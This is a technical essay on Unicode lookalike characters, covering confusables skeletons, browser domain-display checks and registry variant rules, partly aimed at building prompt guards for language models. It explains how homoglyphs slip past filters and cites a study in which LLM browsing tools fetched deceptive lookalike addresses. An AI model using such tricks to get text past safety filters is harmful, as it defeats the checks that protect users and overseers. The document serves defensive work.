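The programmer Erik van der Poel ran a program over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs. Mark Davis, an editor of the standard until version 17, later did the same with the fonts on Windows and Macintosh computers. Volunteers from Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies added lists, some from native speakers of languages with different writing systems. More candidates came from the compatibility mappings behind NFKC. The compilers then looked at the candidates in common fonts, mainly those used in the menus and address bars of major operating systems, and dropped any pair that always looked distinct at ordinary sizes.

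The next step made the table transitive, so that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. The method requires this because two strings match when their skeletons are equal, and equality is transitive. Visual resemblance is not transitive, so the characters at the two ends of a chain may look rather different even if each character closely resembles the next.

Unicode's confusables table treats the Turkish dotless ı and i as a match because they look the same with an acute accent, although readers can see whether the bare letters have a dot. The table also maps the digit 1, capital I and small l to l, so "Ill" and "111" have the same skeleton, "lll". Treating them as lookalikes is reasonable in many sans-serif fonts but not in most serif fonts.

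A program could instead measure how close two characters look and accept only close matches. The Unicode Consortium considered this but decided against it for now because it would need much more computation and better data. It accepts that the present test will sometimes match strings that a reader could tell apart. These false matches cause a registry an occasional dispute over a name, but a guard that reads millions of messages would encounter them much more often.

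### Why a skeleton is not cleaned-up text

The table also changes plain ASCII. The digit 0 becomes the letter O, 1 and the capital I become l, and m becomes rn. Entries like the last one led the developer michaelbutler to report a library's data as faulty, because it listed only "rn" as a lookalike of m and only "vv" as a lookalike of w.

Suppose the bank adds a rule for "account number". In the skeleton of an ordinary message, those words become "account nurnber", so a search for "account number" finds nothing. The program also has to compute the skeleton of the phrase and look for that in the skeleton of the message.

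Even then, some ordinary English words collide. "Modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton, "rnodern". Searching inside longer strings adds matches between words that aren't lookalikes. The skeleton of "mail" is "rnail", which contains "nail", so a rule for "nail" would fire on every message containing "mail" unless it matched only whole words. Domain registries rarely have this problem because they compare whole names.

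Capital letters cause a different difficulty, because the table distinguishes between cases. Suppose the rule looks for "invoice" and a customer types "INVOICE":

- If the program computes the skeleton and then folds case, it gets "lnvolce" and misses the word.
- If the program folds case first, it gets "invoice" and finds it. But it then misses "paypaI" with a capital I at the end, because folding turns that I into i before the table can turn it into l.

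A program that wants to catch both needs two comparison copies.

The Unicode Consortium describes skeletons as "a hodgepodge of different scripts", unfit to show to users, and states that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". The mappings would turn "account10" into "accountlO", so a guard that forwarded skeletons to a language model would corrupt every price and date containing a 0 or 1. A classifier that reads skeletons would also have to classify words such as "nurnber", the skeleton of "number", which rarely occur in classifier training data.

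### Conflicts with NFKC

NFKC maps characters by what they stand for, while confusables.txt maps them by what they look like. According to paultendo, the two map 31 characters to different Latin letters or digits. One is the long s (ſ), which confusables.txt turns into f instead of s, so the skeleton of "Teſt" is "Teft". The other 30 are styled forms of the capital I (16 characters), the digit 0 (seven) and the digit 1 (seven). For instance, NFKC turns a mathematical bold I into a plain I, but confusables.txt turns it into an l.

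Those 30 conflicts disappear if a program runs NFKC and then computes the full skeleton. NFKC turns the bold I into a plain I, which the table maps to l, the same letter it gives for the bold I directly. The long s remains a problem in either order. A program that runs NFKC first will match "teſt" with "test" but not "ſile" with "file". A program that only computes skeletons will match "ſile" with "file" but not "teſt" with "test".

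For usernames, paultendo recommends running NFKC first, then rejecting any name that still contains a lookalike of a Latin letter instead of rewriting it. This needs a much shorter table. A script keeps only the entries that map a single character to a Latin letter or digit, then drops the 766 that NFKC already handles and the 31 conflicts. That leaves 605 entries, to which paultendo added eight small capitals missing from the Consortium's file.

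The script also drops every entry for an ASCII letter or digit, so m, I, 0 and 1 stay as they are. English text passes through such a table unchanged, which makes it a better starting point for a filter than the full file. But the filter can no longer catch "paypa1", and it also misses lookalikes between two non-Latin scripts.

A shortened table must match the normalization that runs before it. Most software does not run NFKC before the check, as paultendo found in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*. The standard and Chrome's code use NFD, the Rust programming language uses NFC, and the web framework Django does not normalize at all. Such software still needs the entries that paultendo removed.

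### Pairs missing from the table

David Corbett suggested a batch of missing lookalike pairs in 2018 and 2019, and the Unicode Consortium added many of them in its 2026 revision. In one, the Lao vowel sign ແ looks like the sign ເ typed twice. The batch also covers Thai, Khmer, Sinhala, Tibetan and Thaana, the script of the Maldives. Roozbeh Pournader, who reviewed the suggestions, started with pairs made up entirely of characters that the Consortium allows in identifiers, because these can make two permitted names look alike.

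The standard mainly collects data on confusable characters used in identifiers. This makes sense for domain names, but a prompt may contain any character. The standard also says that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention, so its coverage is likely to be thinnest for the characters that a guard for Thai or Khmer prompts most needs.

Script specialists find omissions that font comparisons miss. *Response to PRI 451*, a 2022 comment on the standard, compared the Consortium's file with the rules that ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, had published for almost all the scripts in wide use. Panels of local experts and users had decided which characters in each script must exclude one another. The comment recommended adding an entry wherever the panels had acted mainly on appearance and the file had none.

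Automated searches produce much longer lists. In 2020 Deng, Linsky and Wright trained a neural network to place pictures of similar characters close together, and found 8,452 lookalikes that the file did not record, as paultendo recounts in *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*. Deng, Linsky and Wright also noted that the file had too few Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The Unicode Consortium is still filling that gap, and in November 2026 it assigned its editors nine more sets of Han characters to add, including 言 and 訁, two forms of the character for speech.

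In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo drew characters in 230 fonts and scored each pair of images for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The closest new match, at 0.998, was between l and the "I longa", a tall I from Latin inscriptions. Almost half of the 793 characters (377) resemble l, i or j, which are mostly a vertical stroke and so look like many other characters.

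A high score does not show that a character would deceive anyone. The third-ranked match is a letter of Nabataean, the script of ancient Petra, which few people will ever see beside Latin text. The comparison also sometimes used different fonts for the two characters. A later post in the same series covers errors that arise when two characters have similar shapes but different sizes. The matches are best seen as candidates for the kind of review the Consortium's volunteers do.

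### Fonts and sequences

The skeleton's table has to give one answer for all fonts, so it treats capital I and small l as equal. They look nearly the same in many sans-serif fonts, but fonts for programmers usually make them easy to tell apart. The Unicode Consortium points out that an accented letter may look like the plain one to people who don't know what the accent means, but the skeleton keeps accents, so it does not match "é" with "e".

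A language model works from code points, so fonts make no difference to it. The confusables table is therefore a good guide to what a clerk would see in the log, but only indirect evidence of what the model understood.

Each line of the file maps a single code point to one or more others, so the table also cannot match two sequences that look alike as a whole but whose individual characters look different. The standard's example is the Tamil honorific shri, which people can write with the letter sha (U+0BB6) or the letter sa (U+0BB8), followed by the same three code points. The two letters are normally easy to tell apart, but on some very common platforms the two spellings look exactly the same. Mapping sha to sa would catch this case but would also merge the letters in every other Tamil word.

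A letter with a mark can also look the same as the letter alone. For example, the letter i followed by a combining dot above may look just like a plain i, because the mark covers the dot that is already there. The standard suggests a separate, optional check that forbids such sequences, as well as repeated marks and runs of more than four marks.

### Changes between versions

Unlike normalization, the confusables data are not guaranteed to be stable, so a character's prototype may change from one version to the next. The Unicode Consortium therefore tells programmers to recompute stored skeletons with every update and to exchange skeletons only between systems that use the same version.

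Suppose a guard for Lao text stored the skeletons of its forbidden phrases under an older table, in which ແ was its own prototype. A routine library update then brings in the 2026 data, which maps ແ to two ເ signs. The guard now converts every ແ in a message, but the stored skeletons still contain ແ, so the rule would miss any forbidden phrase containing ແ, even in its normal spelling. Storing the phrases themselves and computing their skeletons when the program starts avoids this.

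Readers of the standard's text get little warning of such changes. The notice for the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) lists a clearer definition of one term and the removal of outdated text, but the Consortium also heavily revised the table. In one change, it made the danda (।), the Hindi full stop, a lookalike of the vertical bar because contributors to one of its own projects, which uses the bar as a syntax character, sometimes confused the two. As a result, the skeleton of a Hindi paragraph no longer contains dandas.

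The same revision removed entries that had never worked. For example, the file had listed Ȧ and Å as a pair, but step 1 splits each letter into an A and a mark before the program consults the file, and the file does not treat a dot above and a ring above as lookalikes. The algorithm therefore kept the two letters distinct. Hundreds of Han characters had equally useless entries. Reading the file can mislead developers about what a filter will catch, so testing actual strings is safer.

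In tables before version 7.0, the skeleton mapping was not always idempotent, a more serious fault and the same kind as Spotify's. The Unicode Consortium advises anyone still using those tables to update them and rebuild all stored skeletons.

### Genuine words that match across scripts

The Russian word сор means "litter". The table maps its three letters, U+0441, U+043E and U+0440, to c, o and p, so its skeleton is "cop" and the two words are whole-script confusables. A filter that searches skeletons for the English word "cop" would flag a Russian complaint about rubbish in a stairwell, even though nobody has disguised anything.

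Such coincidences are common because Cyrillic and Latin share many shapes. The standard describes how to check whether a string has a whole-script confusable. A program takes all the strings that share its skeleton, discards those that have a script in common with it, and looks for a single-script string among the rest. The Unicode Consortium warns that this test will flag a large number of legitimate strings in both alphabets. It used to publish a data file for the test but withdrew it in the update for Unicode 9.0 because, according to its *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms*, the result depends on which characters an application supports. For instance, a service that does not accept the palochka has fewer Cyrillic lookalikes to check.

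Context can help distinguish an innocent match from a suspicious one. In the standard's "circle" example, the Latin word is unremarkable in circle.com, as is its Cyrillic lookalike under .рф, the Cyrillic ending for Russia. A browser might warn the user if either word appeared under the other's ending. The mismatch is only a hint, since many legitimate names combine a label in one script with an ending in another. Chrome also compares a name's skeleton with those of popular sites.

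A message to the bank has no domain ending to check, but it does have neighbouring words. A filter could run the script check on each word and apply the confusables table only to words that mix scripts. It would then map the Cyrillic letter in "trаnsfer" to Latin and leave the Russian word сор unchanged, along with the rest of its sentence. But it would miss English words spelled entirely in Cyrillic letters. To catch those, the filter would have to flag a lone Cyrillic word in an English sentence, which would also flag customers who quote a Russian street name.

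## How browsers decide which domain names to display

Chrome, Firefox and Safari all start from Unicode's data, but each adds its own rules. If a browser displays a lookalike name in its original characters, the user may trust the wrong site, but if it displays a genuine international name in Punycode, the owner's customers see a string such as xn--bcher-kva.de, which few of them can read.

### Chrome's checks, in order

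Chrome judges each label of a name separately, and a label that fails any check appears in Punycode. Since version 51 the result has not depended on the user's language settings. Chromium lists the checks in roughly this order:

1. Convert the label from Punycode to Unicode with the UTS #46 mapping. A label fails if the conversion produces an error, for instance because the label starts with a combining mark.
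2. Check that Unicode recommends every character for identifiers and that none is on Chrome's own list of exclusions.
3. Check the mixture of scripts. Chrome uses Unicode's Highly Restrictive level and adds that Latin letters mixed with Chinese, Japanese or Korean must be plain ASCII.
4. Check that all the digits come from one number system.
5. Look for marks that a reader would not see, such as the same combining mark twice in a row.
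6. Look for characters outside their usual setting. Catalan, for example, puts a middle dot between two l's, and Chrome accepts the dot only there.
7. Look for whole-script confusables, taking the top-level domain into account.
8. Reject labels made up only of digits and digit lookalikes, and labels that match a list of dangerous patterns.
9. Strip the accents from the name, compute its skeleton and compare it with the skeletons of popular sites.

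According to comments in an older version of Chromium's code (2017), the exclusion list includes the Unicode hyphen U+2010, which looks like the ordinary one, and a curly apostrophe that is hard to notice beside a letter. On Macs it also includes some Tibetan characters that the system font drew as blanks.

Several of the dangerous patterns involve Japanese letters that look like a slash, such as ノ and ン. Chrome rejects these letters only when they have non-Japanese characters on both sides. Banning them next to any Latin letter would block a name like ビタミンb6 ("vitamin B6"), where ン comes just before the b.

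Until October 2017, Chrome displayed domain names that mixed Latin with almost any one other script. *Change the script mixing policy to highly restrictive* (Shin, 2017) argued that tightening this rule would have almost no effect on legitimate names. The registries for .com, .net and .org, and country registries that offered internationalized names, already refused to mix Latin with any scripts except those used for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The change would protect users from names under top-level domains with laxer rules, and it let the developers delete several special cases.

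To catch whole-script confusables, the 2017 code lists the Cyrillic, Hebrew and Ethiopic letters that resemble Latin ones. A label fails the check if all its letters are on the list for its script, unless that script is expected under the domain's ending. Cyrillic is expected under endings that contain a Cyrillic letter, such as .рф, or that host many Cyrillic names, such as .ru, .bg or .ua. A Russian word with a distinctive letter such as ж passes even under .com. The developers kept the Ethiopic list short to avoid flagging genuine names.

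Chrome also uses a domain name's ending as a clue to its language. It accepts the Icelandic þ, which can imitate b or p, only under Iceland's .is, and the Azerbaijani ə only under .az, except when the letter is the whole label.

### The comparison with popular sites

The skeleton comparison dates from 2017, the year of Zheng's fake apple.com. *Add checks against spoofing attempt at top domains*, by the same developer writing as jungshik, describes it. Chrome stores the skeletons of the 10,000 most popular domains, so it can check a name with one lookup.

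Chrome removes accents before computing the skeleton, so that "googlé" matches "google". It separately turns ł into l, ø into o and đ into d, because Unicode does not decompose those letters into a base letter and an accent. The developers also added to Unicode's table of lookalike characters, at first with a few pairs such as the Cyrillic п and the Latin n, and later with dozens of characters, including Thai, Georgian and Chinese ones.

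The new check added about 59 kilobytes to the browser and raised the average time for judging a name from 3.3 to 5.5 microseconds. In a test on about a million international names under .com, the number that Chrome displayed in Punycode rose from 3,018 to 4,571, still under half a percent. The test did not show how many of the extra 1,553 were deceptive. In the review of the change, another developer, Ryan Sleevi, suggested searching the full list of .com names for matching skeletons and sending browsers a blocklist. This would have needed less data in the browser but would have been reactive and limited to .com.

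Chrome's test cases include the German bücher.de ("books") and a Cyrillic imitation of "scope", which illustrate how the checks work together.

| Check | bücher.de | "scope" in Cyrillic, under .рф | Zheng's name, under .com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded form | xn--bcher-kva.de | xn--e1argc3h.xn--p1ai | xn--80ak6aa92e.com |
| Conversion and allowed characters | passes | passes | passes |
| Script mixing | passes, all Latin | passes, all Cyrillic | passes, all Cyrillic |
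| Digits and invisible marks | passes, has none | passes, has none | passes, has none |
| Whole-script confusables | passes, already Latin | passes, because .рф is Cyrillic | fails, because .com is not |
| Popular sites | compared as bucher.de, no match | no match | not needed |
| Display | bücher.de | Cyrillic letters | Punycode |

Chromium's *url_formatter_unittest.cc* shows that the Cyrillic lookalike of "scope" appears in Cyrillic letters under .рф and in Punycode under .com. The popular-site check does not catch the .рф name because it compares whole registered names, including the ending, and scope.com has a different ending.

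Even without the whole-script check, Zheng's name would match apple.com in the last step. Unicode's library had mapped the palochka to a different letter from the l in "apple", so Chrome computes two skeletons for any name that contains a palochka. The comparison with popular sites is the main protection under .ru, where the whole-script check makes an exception.

### Chrome's warning page

Displaying a domain name in Punycode helps only people who look at the address bar. In June 2019, Chrome 75 added a warning for addresses that resemble sites the user has recently visited, according to Chromium Blog's *New Chrome Protections from Deception* (2019). The blog's example was "go0gle.com", which contains only ASCII characters, so the display checks would not convert it to Punycode.

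Chrome skips the full-page warning if the user's engagement with the site is at least medium, according to a score the browser keeps for each site. It also skips the warning for sites on its built-in list of popular domains and for any site where the user has already clicked "Ignore" in the same tab. Otherwise, Chrome compares the name's skeleton with those of the user's recently visited sites and the top 500 domains. If it finds a match, it blocks the page and shows a warning that typically begins "Did you mean". All of this happens on the user's own computer.

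The owner of example.com may also have bought éxample.com to keep it from impostors. Chrome could warn visitors about the second name, but it doesn't if the site immediately redirects them to the first. The server has to send the redirect, because Chrome doesn't count redirects written into the page.

In the tests from Chromium (2018), the warning now stops names that fail the display checks as well as skeleton matches. For example, it stops the Cyrillic "scope" under .com, whether or not the name imitates a site the user knows. One exception is a name consisting of a pizza emoji, which fails the standard library's check but gets through because it contains only emoji and ASCII. The German bank name sparkasse-gießen.de also gets through, although older versions of Chrome kept every encoded label containing ß in Punycode.

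Chromium's *"Lookalike" Warnings in Google Chrome* describes a milder warning, a small bubble that Chrome shows when it is less certain. Chrome also looks for names a few keystrokes away from a known name and for names that contain another site's full address. The keystroke test helps with the digit 0. Unicode's table maps 0 to a capital O, so "go0gle" and "google" have different skeletons.

The developers expect some mistaken warnings and try to limit them. They announce each new check to site owners through the browser's developer console at least one release before users see any warnings. They then monitor which sites trigger the most warnings, turn off the mistaken ones and, for several months, accept requests for review. Companies can disable warnings for their own domains, and users can always continue to the site. The stated aim is to force attackers to use less convincing lookalikes,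 which people are more likely to notice.

### Firefox and the responsibility of registries

Firefox's old whitelist of top-level domains took a lot of work to maintain. Each registry had to apply separately, and Mozilla checked its rules for preventing lookalike names and sometimes demanded changes before approving it. In 2012, with more than 1,000 new top-level domains on the way, Mozilla decided it could not keep the list up to date.

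The new script test started from Unicode's Moderately Restrictive level. Firefox also shows Punycode for labels that combine number systems, repeat the same mark, or mix characters found only in simplified Chinese with ones found only in traditional Chinese. Mozilla at first kept the whitelist alongside these rules, so names under approved endings skipped the checks. Mozilla scheduled the whitelist's removal in the security review of the change and has since marked that task as resolved.

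Mozilla's *Security/Reviews/IDN* records that the developers wanted to protect users and to treat all scripts equally. They concluded that a name must look the same in every copy of Firefox, because otherwise its owner could not know how many customers saw gibberish. This ruled out basing the display on the user's language and showing warnings to only some users.

The review knowingly accepted whole-script lookalikes. Its example is сахар, Russian for "sugar", which has the Latin twin "caxap". The developers gave several reasons:

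- Other browsers already relied on script-mixing rules, and nobody had reported trouble with whole-script lookalikes.
- A browser has milliseconds to open a site and no list of all registered names, while a registrar has both the time and access to the list.
- If registries let their customers attack one another, they should take the blame.

Chrome compares domain names with those of popular sites, which partly answers the argument about time because the browser can check a short list in microseconds. But that list protects only the sites on it. If an attacker imitates the name of a small sugar merchant, only the registry can notice every time.

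Firefox's policy has since moved somewhat towards Chrome's. By September 2026, Firefox also checked for confusable letters and digits, and some of these checks depended on the top-level domain, according to *IDN homograph attack*, a page on Punycoder, a website about Punycode.

### Safari's list of scripts

Safari first limits which scripts it will display in domain names. In March 2005, weeks after the fake paypal.com, Gruber (2005) noted that an Apple update had disallowed scripts resembling the Latin alphabet, and called it a good solution. Safari's list of allowed scripts left out Cyrillic, Greek and Cherokee. Tounsi explained on a mailing list of the W3C, the web standards body, that users could add them by editing a file. Doing so exposed users to the known lookalikes.

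Safari's current rules are in its engine, WebKit. Debian's copy of the relevant source file, *URLHelpers.cpp*, still has a default list of scripts that omits those three. The list also omits Bengali, Georgian and Telugu, so names in those scripts appear in Punycode. It includes Deseret, a phonetic alphabet for English from nineteenth-century Utah, but a later check treats every Deseret character as a lookalike, so Safari shows those names in Punycode too.

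In that later check, WebKit rejects individual characters, including slash and hyphen lookalikes, fractions, phonetic symbols, invisible characters and the padlock emoji, which could suggest a secure connection. It rejects a few letters only next to certain others. For example, it rejects the Thai letter ก beside a Latin letter but allows it within a Thai word. The Turkish dotless ı is not on the list of rejected characters because, according to a code comment, readers can tell it from i and Turkish needs it. The list does include ọ, although Vietnamese and Yoruba use it.

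WebKit has separate rules for Cyrillic names. It recognizes a series of Cyrillic endings, including .рф, .укр for Ukraine and .срб for Serbia, and has a set of permitted characters for each. Under .рф these are the modern Russian letters, digits and the hyphen, so the Russian сахар.рф displays normally. The Cyrillic "scope" appears in Punycode even under .рф, because its first letter is Macedonian. Zheng's domain name also appears in Punycode, as would any Cyrillic name under .com, even a harmless one.

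Mozilla's security review called Safari's ban "culturally imperialistic". The ban provides simple and predictable protection against Cyrillic lookalikes, but it disadvantages owners of Cyrillic names outside the approved endings.

### Fallbacks, protected lists and browsing history

When a name looks doubtful, all three browsers change how they display it but still open the address. A mistaken decision makes the owner's domain name harder to read but does not take the site offline, so browsers can use rules that would be too crude for blocking. Chrome's warning page does interrupt the user, but it has more exemptions, and people can click past it.

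Showing Punycode more often can make genuine international names easier to imitate, although the fallback is supposed to protect them. A Mozilla developer pointed out that Punycode names tend to look alike and mean nothing to people who could have read the original. Someone used to seeing a bank's name as a jumble after xn-- may not notice a different jumble.

Chrome keeps the comparison manageable by checking a name against a protected list of names that attackers are likely to imitate, rather than against every other domain name. The list doesn't protect less popular sites, but a user's history can cover some of them. If someone logs in to a small credit union every week, a lookalike of its address matches a site in that person's history, even if the credit union is far outside the top 500.

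Firefox's developers also considered using browsing history. In Mozilla's *IDN spoofing with combining marks (especially i,j,l)*, one suggested showing Punycode when a name resembled a site in the user's history but was spelled differently. Users could still fall for imitations of sites they had never visited, but they probably had no password there to lose. The check would not help users who clear their history whenever they close the browser, and it might slow page loading.

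Chrome separates its display rules, which give every user the same result, from its warnings, which depend on the user. This partly meets Mozilla's demand for consistency, though a site owner still cannot know how many visitors get a warning.

### Tests of browsers from 2015 to 2020

*Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing* (Hu, Jan and colleagues, 2021) tested these policies with an automated tool that ran more than 9,000 test cases. It covered versions of Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Edge, Internet Explorer and the mobile versions of Chrome and Safari dating from January 2015 to April 2020. Every browser had weaknesses that let some lookalikes through. Browsers did not always become stricter over time. Chrome reversed some rules and displayed certain lookalikes again, according to Punycoder to avoid disrupting legitimate names.

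Punycoder also gives the study's detection rates on 1,855 lookalike names that people had registered. Chrome displayed 64.1% of them in Punycode, Safari 9.7% and Firefox 6.1%. Safari doesn't display Cyrillic or Greek letters under most domain endings, so its low rate suggests that most of the names used other characters, probably accented Latin letters, which Safari and Firefox mostly display. Chrome strips accents before comparing names with popular sites, which would explain its higher rate.

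*IDN homograph spoofing by mixing latin with accented latin extended glyphs*, a research team's report to Mozilla filed by wanggang1107, included examples that imitated well-known names with accented or otherwise unusual Latin letters. A Mozilla developer replied that no scripts were mixed, because those letters belong to the Latin script, and that "it's the World Wide Web, not the English Web". Banning the dotless ı would rule out many Turkish words. Another developer considered Chrome's list of popular skeletons the best practical solution, because phishers would gain very little from the names it missed if those names did not imitate banks or other widely used sites. The researcher agreed, and Mozilla closed the report without changing Firefox's rules.

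The rates therefore depend heavily on what counts as a lookalike. joaofavoretti (2024), in *[Rephrasing] Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, a blog post about the study, notes that an algorithm picked the 1,855 names out of about 900,000. The blogger thought most of the names Chrome missed were very different from the real ones. But the study's user test, which is better evidence than one reader's impression, found that lookalikes that got past the browsers were still highly deceptive.

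According to the same post, the researchers also found that Chrome did not enforce all of its published rules. One possible cause is that Chrome only partly implemented its policy's test for mixed-script confusables. The Unicode library had stopped performing this test on single strings, according to a comment in Chrome's code, so the developers replaced part of it with their own patterns.

Punycoder cites a 2022 study by the internet company Akamai, which found 6,670 active lookalike domains in 32 days of name lookups and 29,071 devices that accessed at least one of them. This is far more traffic than Holgers and colleagues saw in their university department in 2006, though a lookup does not show that anyone lost a password or money.

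### Lookalikes that avoid the character checks

The checks in Chrome, Firefox and Safari mostly examine characters and scripts. Miao, Li and colleagues, in *BEYONDGLYPH*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, looked for lookalikes that exploit other features of domain names. They tested five kinds:

- Punctuation that resembles a dot, so the reader misjudges where one part of the name ends.
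- Groups of ordinary Latin letters that together look like a different letter.
- Invisible control characters that change the order in which the rest appears.
- Names under right-to-left endings, where the browser rearranges the parts on the screen.
- Ordinary ASCII names that start with the Punycode prefix.

All 26 browsers tested accepted lookalike names made with groups of Latin letters, and 21 accepted right-to-left names. Nine of twelve social media apps also opened such addresses without a warning. Some mobile browsers hide the address bar, and showing Punycode there doesn't help when the bar is hidden.

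The result for Latin letters is less alarming than it sounds. Miao and colleagues counted a browser as vulnerable if it opened the address without an explicit warning, and a name written entirely in ASCII has no Punycode form for the browser to show instead. That leaves only a warning like Chrome's, which depends on whether the imitated site is popular or in the user's history. The right-to-left result points to a bigger gap, because those names contain characters that the browser could check, and Unicode's bidiSkeleton takes display order into account.

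Miao and colleagues also tested 17 language models, and all 13 that could retrieve web pages fetched the deceptive addresses. The programs that fetch pages for a model have no address bar and show no warnings, and the model may include the page's content in its answer. The poster does not report how often the answers contained false information, so the finding mainly concerns the missing safeguards. OpenAI, one of the 17 vendors that acknowledged the findings, described them as highly relevant to browsing through language models.

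Miao and colleagues recommend validating addresses in the retrieval system and do not expect retraining the models to solve the problem. That system could use the skeleton comparison and the list of popular sites, but displaying Punycode would not be enough by itself. When a name looks suspicious, the system would have to refuse to fetch the page or ask the user which site they meant.

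## How registries limit lookalike names at registration

A browser has to deal with a lookalike name after somebody already owns it. The companies that issue domain names can refuse it beforehand.

A registry, such as Verisign for .com, runs a top-level domain and keeps the master list of names in it. A registrar, such as GoDaddy, sells names to the public and passes each request to the registry. Because the registry has the whole list, it can check a new name against a small business's as easily as against Google's. When it refuses a lookalike name, it protects people whatever software they use, including programs with no address bar. A registrar knows its customer and can turn a suspicious one away, but that customer can then go to a competitor. In *A Reexamination of Internationalized Domain Names*, Liu, Lu and colleagues counted over 700 registrars selling internationalized names, using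 data from 2017.

### Label generation rules

Registries used to publish their rules in differing formats that were hard to compare or to apply consistently. Davies and Freytag (2016), in *Representing Label Generation Rulesets Using XML*, set out a standard file format, so that any two programs reading the same file reach the same verdict on a label. The format leaves the choice of characters and rules to each registry. A file can contain four kinds of rules:

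- The repertoire lists the permitted code points. A label with any other code point is invalid.
- Context rules limit where a character may appear. Small Japanese kana, for instance, may not begin a label in the top-level rules described below, because they could pass for the full-sized letters.
- Whole-label rules apply to the label as a unit. One can reject a label that mixes two sets of Arabic digits.
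- Variants are code points or sequences that the registry treats as equivalent. If a variant is "blocked", nobody can register the resulting label. If it is "allocatable", the registry reserves the label for the holder of the original.

One example in the standard is the Armenian letter ho (U+0570), which looks identical to the Latin h and to a Cyrillic letter (U+04BB). The Armenian rules do not permit the Latin and Cyrillic letters in Armenian labels but still list both as blocked variants, so registering an Armenian label blocks its lookalikes in the other two scripts.

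Variants can cover cases that Unicode's confusables table cannot, because they can be sequences and can depend on context. Two Khmer consonants look the same only when written beneath another letter, so the top-level rules make them variants only in that position. Variants also don't have to look alike. The Ethiopic rules block letters that sound the same in Amharic, and the Chinese rules link simplified characters with traditional ones.

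### The rules for top-level domains

ICANN applies label generation rules to new internationalized entries in the root zone, which is the list of all top-level domains, such as .com and .рф. *Root Zone Label Generation Rules (RZ LGR-6) Overview and Summary* (2025), the version 6 text that ICANN published for comment, lists 32,990 permitted code points, about a fifth of those in Unicode. Most are Chinese or Korean. The rules permit about 200 Latin letters and 33 Georgian letters, and they allow no digits or hyphens in any script.

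For each script, a panel of experts and users proposes the characters to allow and must justify each one. A second panel checks and combines the proposals. ICANN accepts that some words will be impossible to spell, since domain names only need to help people remember and find sites, not record a language. According to a draft of ICANN's *Next Round Applicant Guidebook* (2024), an applicant whose script has no rules yet must work with the script's community to add it before applying.

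Each label normally has to stay within one script. Japanese is an exception because its writing system combines three scripts. The single-script rule doesn't stop whole-script confusables, which are labels written entirely in one script that look like labels in another. The blocked variants are meant to catch these.

Suppose a registry accepts both Latin and Cyrillic names and has three variant sets that pair the Latin c, o and p with their Cyrillic lookalikes. A police charity already holds "cop". A Russian waste-removal firm now applies for сор, the word for "litter".

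1. The registry checks сор against its Cyrillic rules. All three letters are in the repertoire, so the label is valid.
2. It replaces each letter with the lowest code point in that letter's variant set. The result is called the index label.
3. It compares the index label with those of all registered names, finds that "cop" has the same one, and refuses the application.

| Position | cop, Latin | сор, Cyrillic | Index label |
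|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U+0063 | U+0441 | U+0063 |
| 2 | U+006F | U+043E | U+006F |
| 3 | U+0070 | U+0440 | U+0070 |

If the firm had applied first, the registry would have refused the charity instead. The registry doesn't judge which name is genuine, so an impostor who registers early can shut out the real owner. The firm can still register a longer name that includes a letter such as ж, which is in none of the three sets.

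The index label serves the same purpose as Unicode's skeleton, and it spares the registry from generating every variant of a label. A 20-letter label with two choices for each letter has 1,048,576 variants. This method works only if the variant sets never overlap, so the second panel uses software to check that every mapping runs in both directions and is transitive.

ICANN uses a separate file for each writing system to decide whether a label is valid, and a merged file to find collisions between scripts. A program that used the merged file to check validity would accept labels that mix scripts. The designer of an AI safety filter could make a similar mistake by using one character table both to decide what is acceptable and to find lookalikes.

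### The rules for .com and .eu

Verisign requires every internationalized name to carry a language tag. According to Verisign's *Internationalized Domain Name Registration Rules*, it has lists of permitted characters for 13 languages, including Russian, Greek and Chinese, and rejects any name with a character outside the list for its language. Some lists allow more mixing of scripts than others. Schappo (2015) noted on an ICANN mailing list that the Korean list included Latin letters, which nobody would confuse with Korean ones, while the Russian list allowed only Cyrillic letters, digits and the hyphen.

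Names with any other tag can use any script, but only one. A name tagged as French can therefore consist entirely of Cyrillic letters, and Zheng's false apple.com satisfies this rule. Verisign describes no step that compares a new name with those already registered.

Verisign was once more tolerant of mixed scripts. In February 2005, days after Johanson publicized the fake paypal.com, Verisign's Kane (2005) argued that some communities needed them, such as former Soviet countries that were moving from Cyrillic back to Latin. He also acknowledged that Cyrillic and Greek were the scripts that caused trouble when mixed with Latin.

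EURid, the registry for the European Union's .eu, has stricter rules. It also runs the Cyrillic ending .ею and the Greek ending .ευ, and a name must be in the same script as its ending. An all-Cyrillic imitation of a Latin name therefore cannot exist under .eu.

The Greek ending looks much like the Latin one, so the ending is not enough to tell a Greek name from a Latin one. EURid therefore groups lookalike names into homoglyph bundles and registers only the first name requested from each bundle, as its *Domains mit Sonderzeichen (IDNs)* explains. The holder can later switch to another name in the bundle but loses the first one. EURid removed Cyrillic names from the bundles in October 2019 because the Cyrillic ending already prevents confusion, according to its *What is homoglyph bundling?*, though this depends on people reading to the end of the address.

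Verisign refuses the German ß and the Greek final sigma because IDNA2003 and IDNA2008 interpret those letters differently. EURid accepts ß and puts it in the same bundle as "ss". One person can hold both names, but EURid revokes the later registration if the two end up with different owners.

Changing the rules after people have registered names is slow. When EURid introduced bundles, it let existing lookalikes stay until their owners gave them up. When it opened the Greek ending in November 2019, it copied every active Greek name from .eu to .ευ and ran both versions for three years before removing the .eu versions, according to EURid's *Guidelines for .eu in Greek*.

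### Counts of registered lookalikes

Holgers and colleagues made the first of these counts in 2006. They generated lookalikes of well-known names by replacing up to three characters with entries from Unicode's list, then checked which of them existed in the Domain Name System. They found 162 registered lookalikes of 500 popular sites, and 237 of sites that people in their department had visited. Only 15% of the first group and 12% of the second contained a character outside ASCII. The rest used only Latin characters, so a registry that compares names only across scripts would miss them.

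Few criminals seem to have used the technique in the following years. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, found nine true homograph phishing attacks between January 2007 and June 2014. A Verisign employee cited that figure in the email thread that includes Schappo's message and concluded that people were overstating the problem. Verisign had an interest in this conclusion because it sells such names through registrars, but the count came from the coalition.

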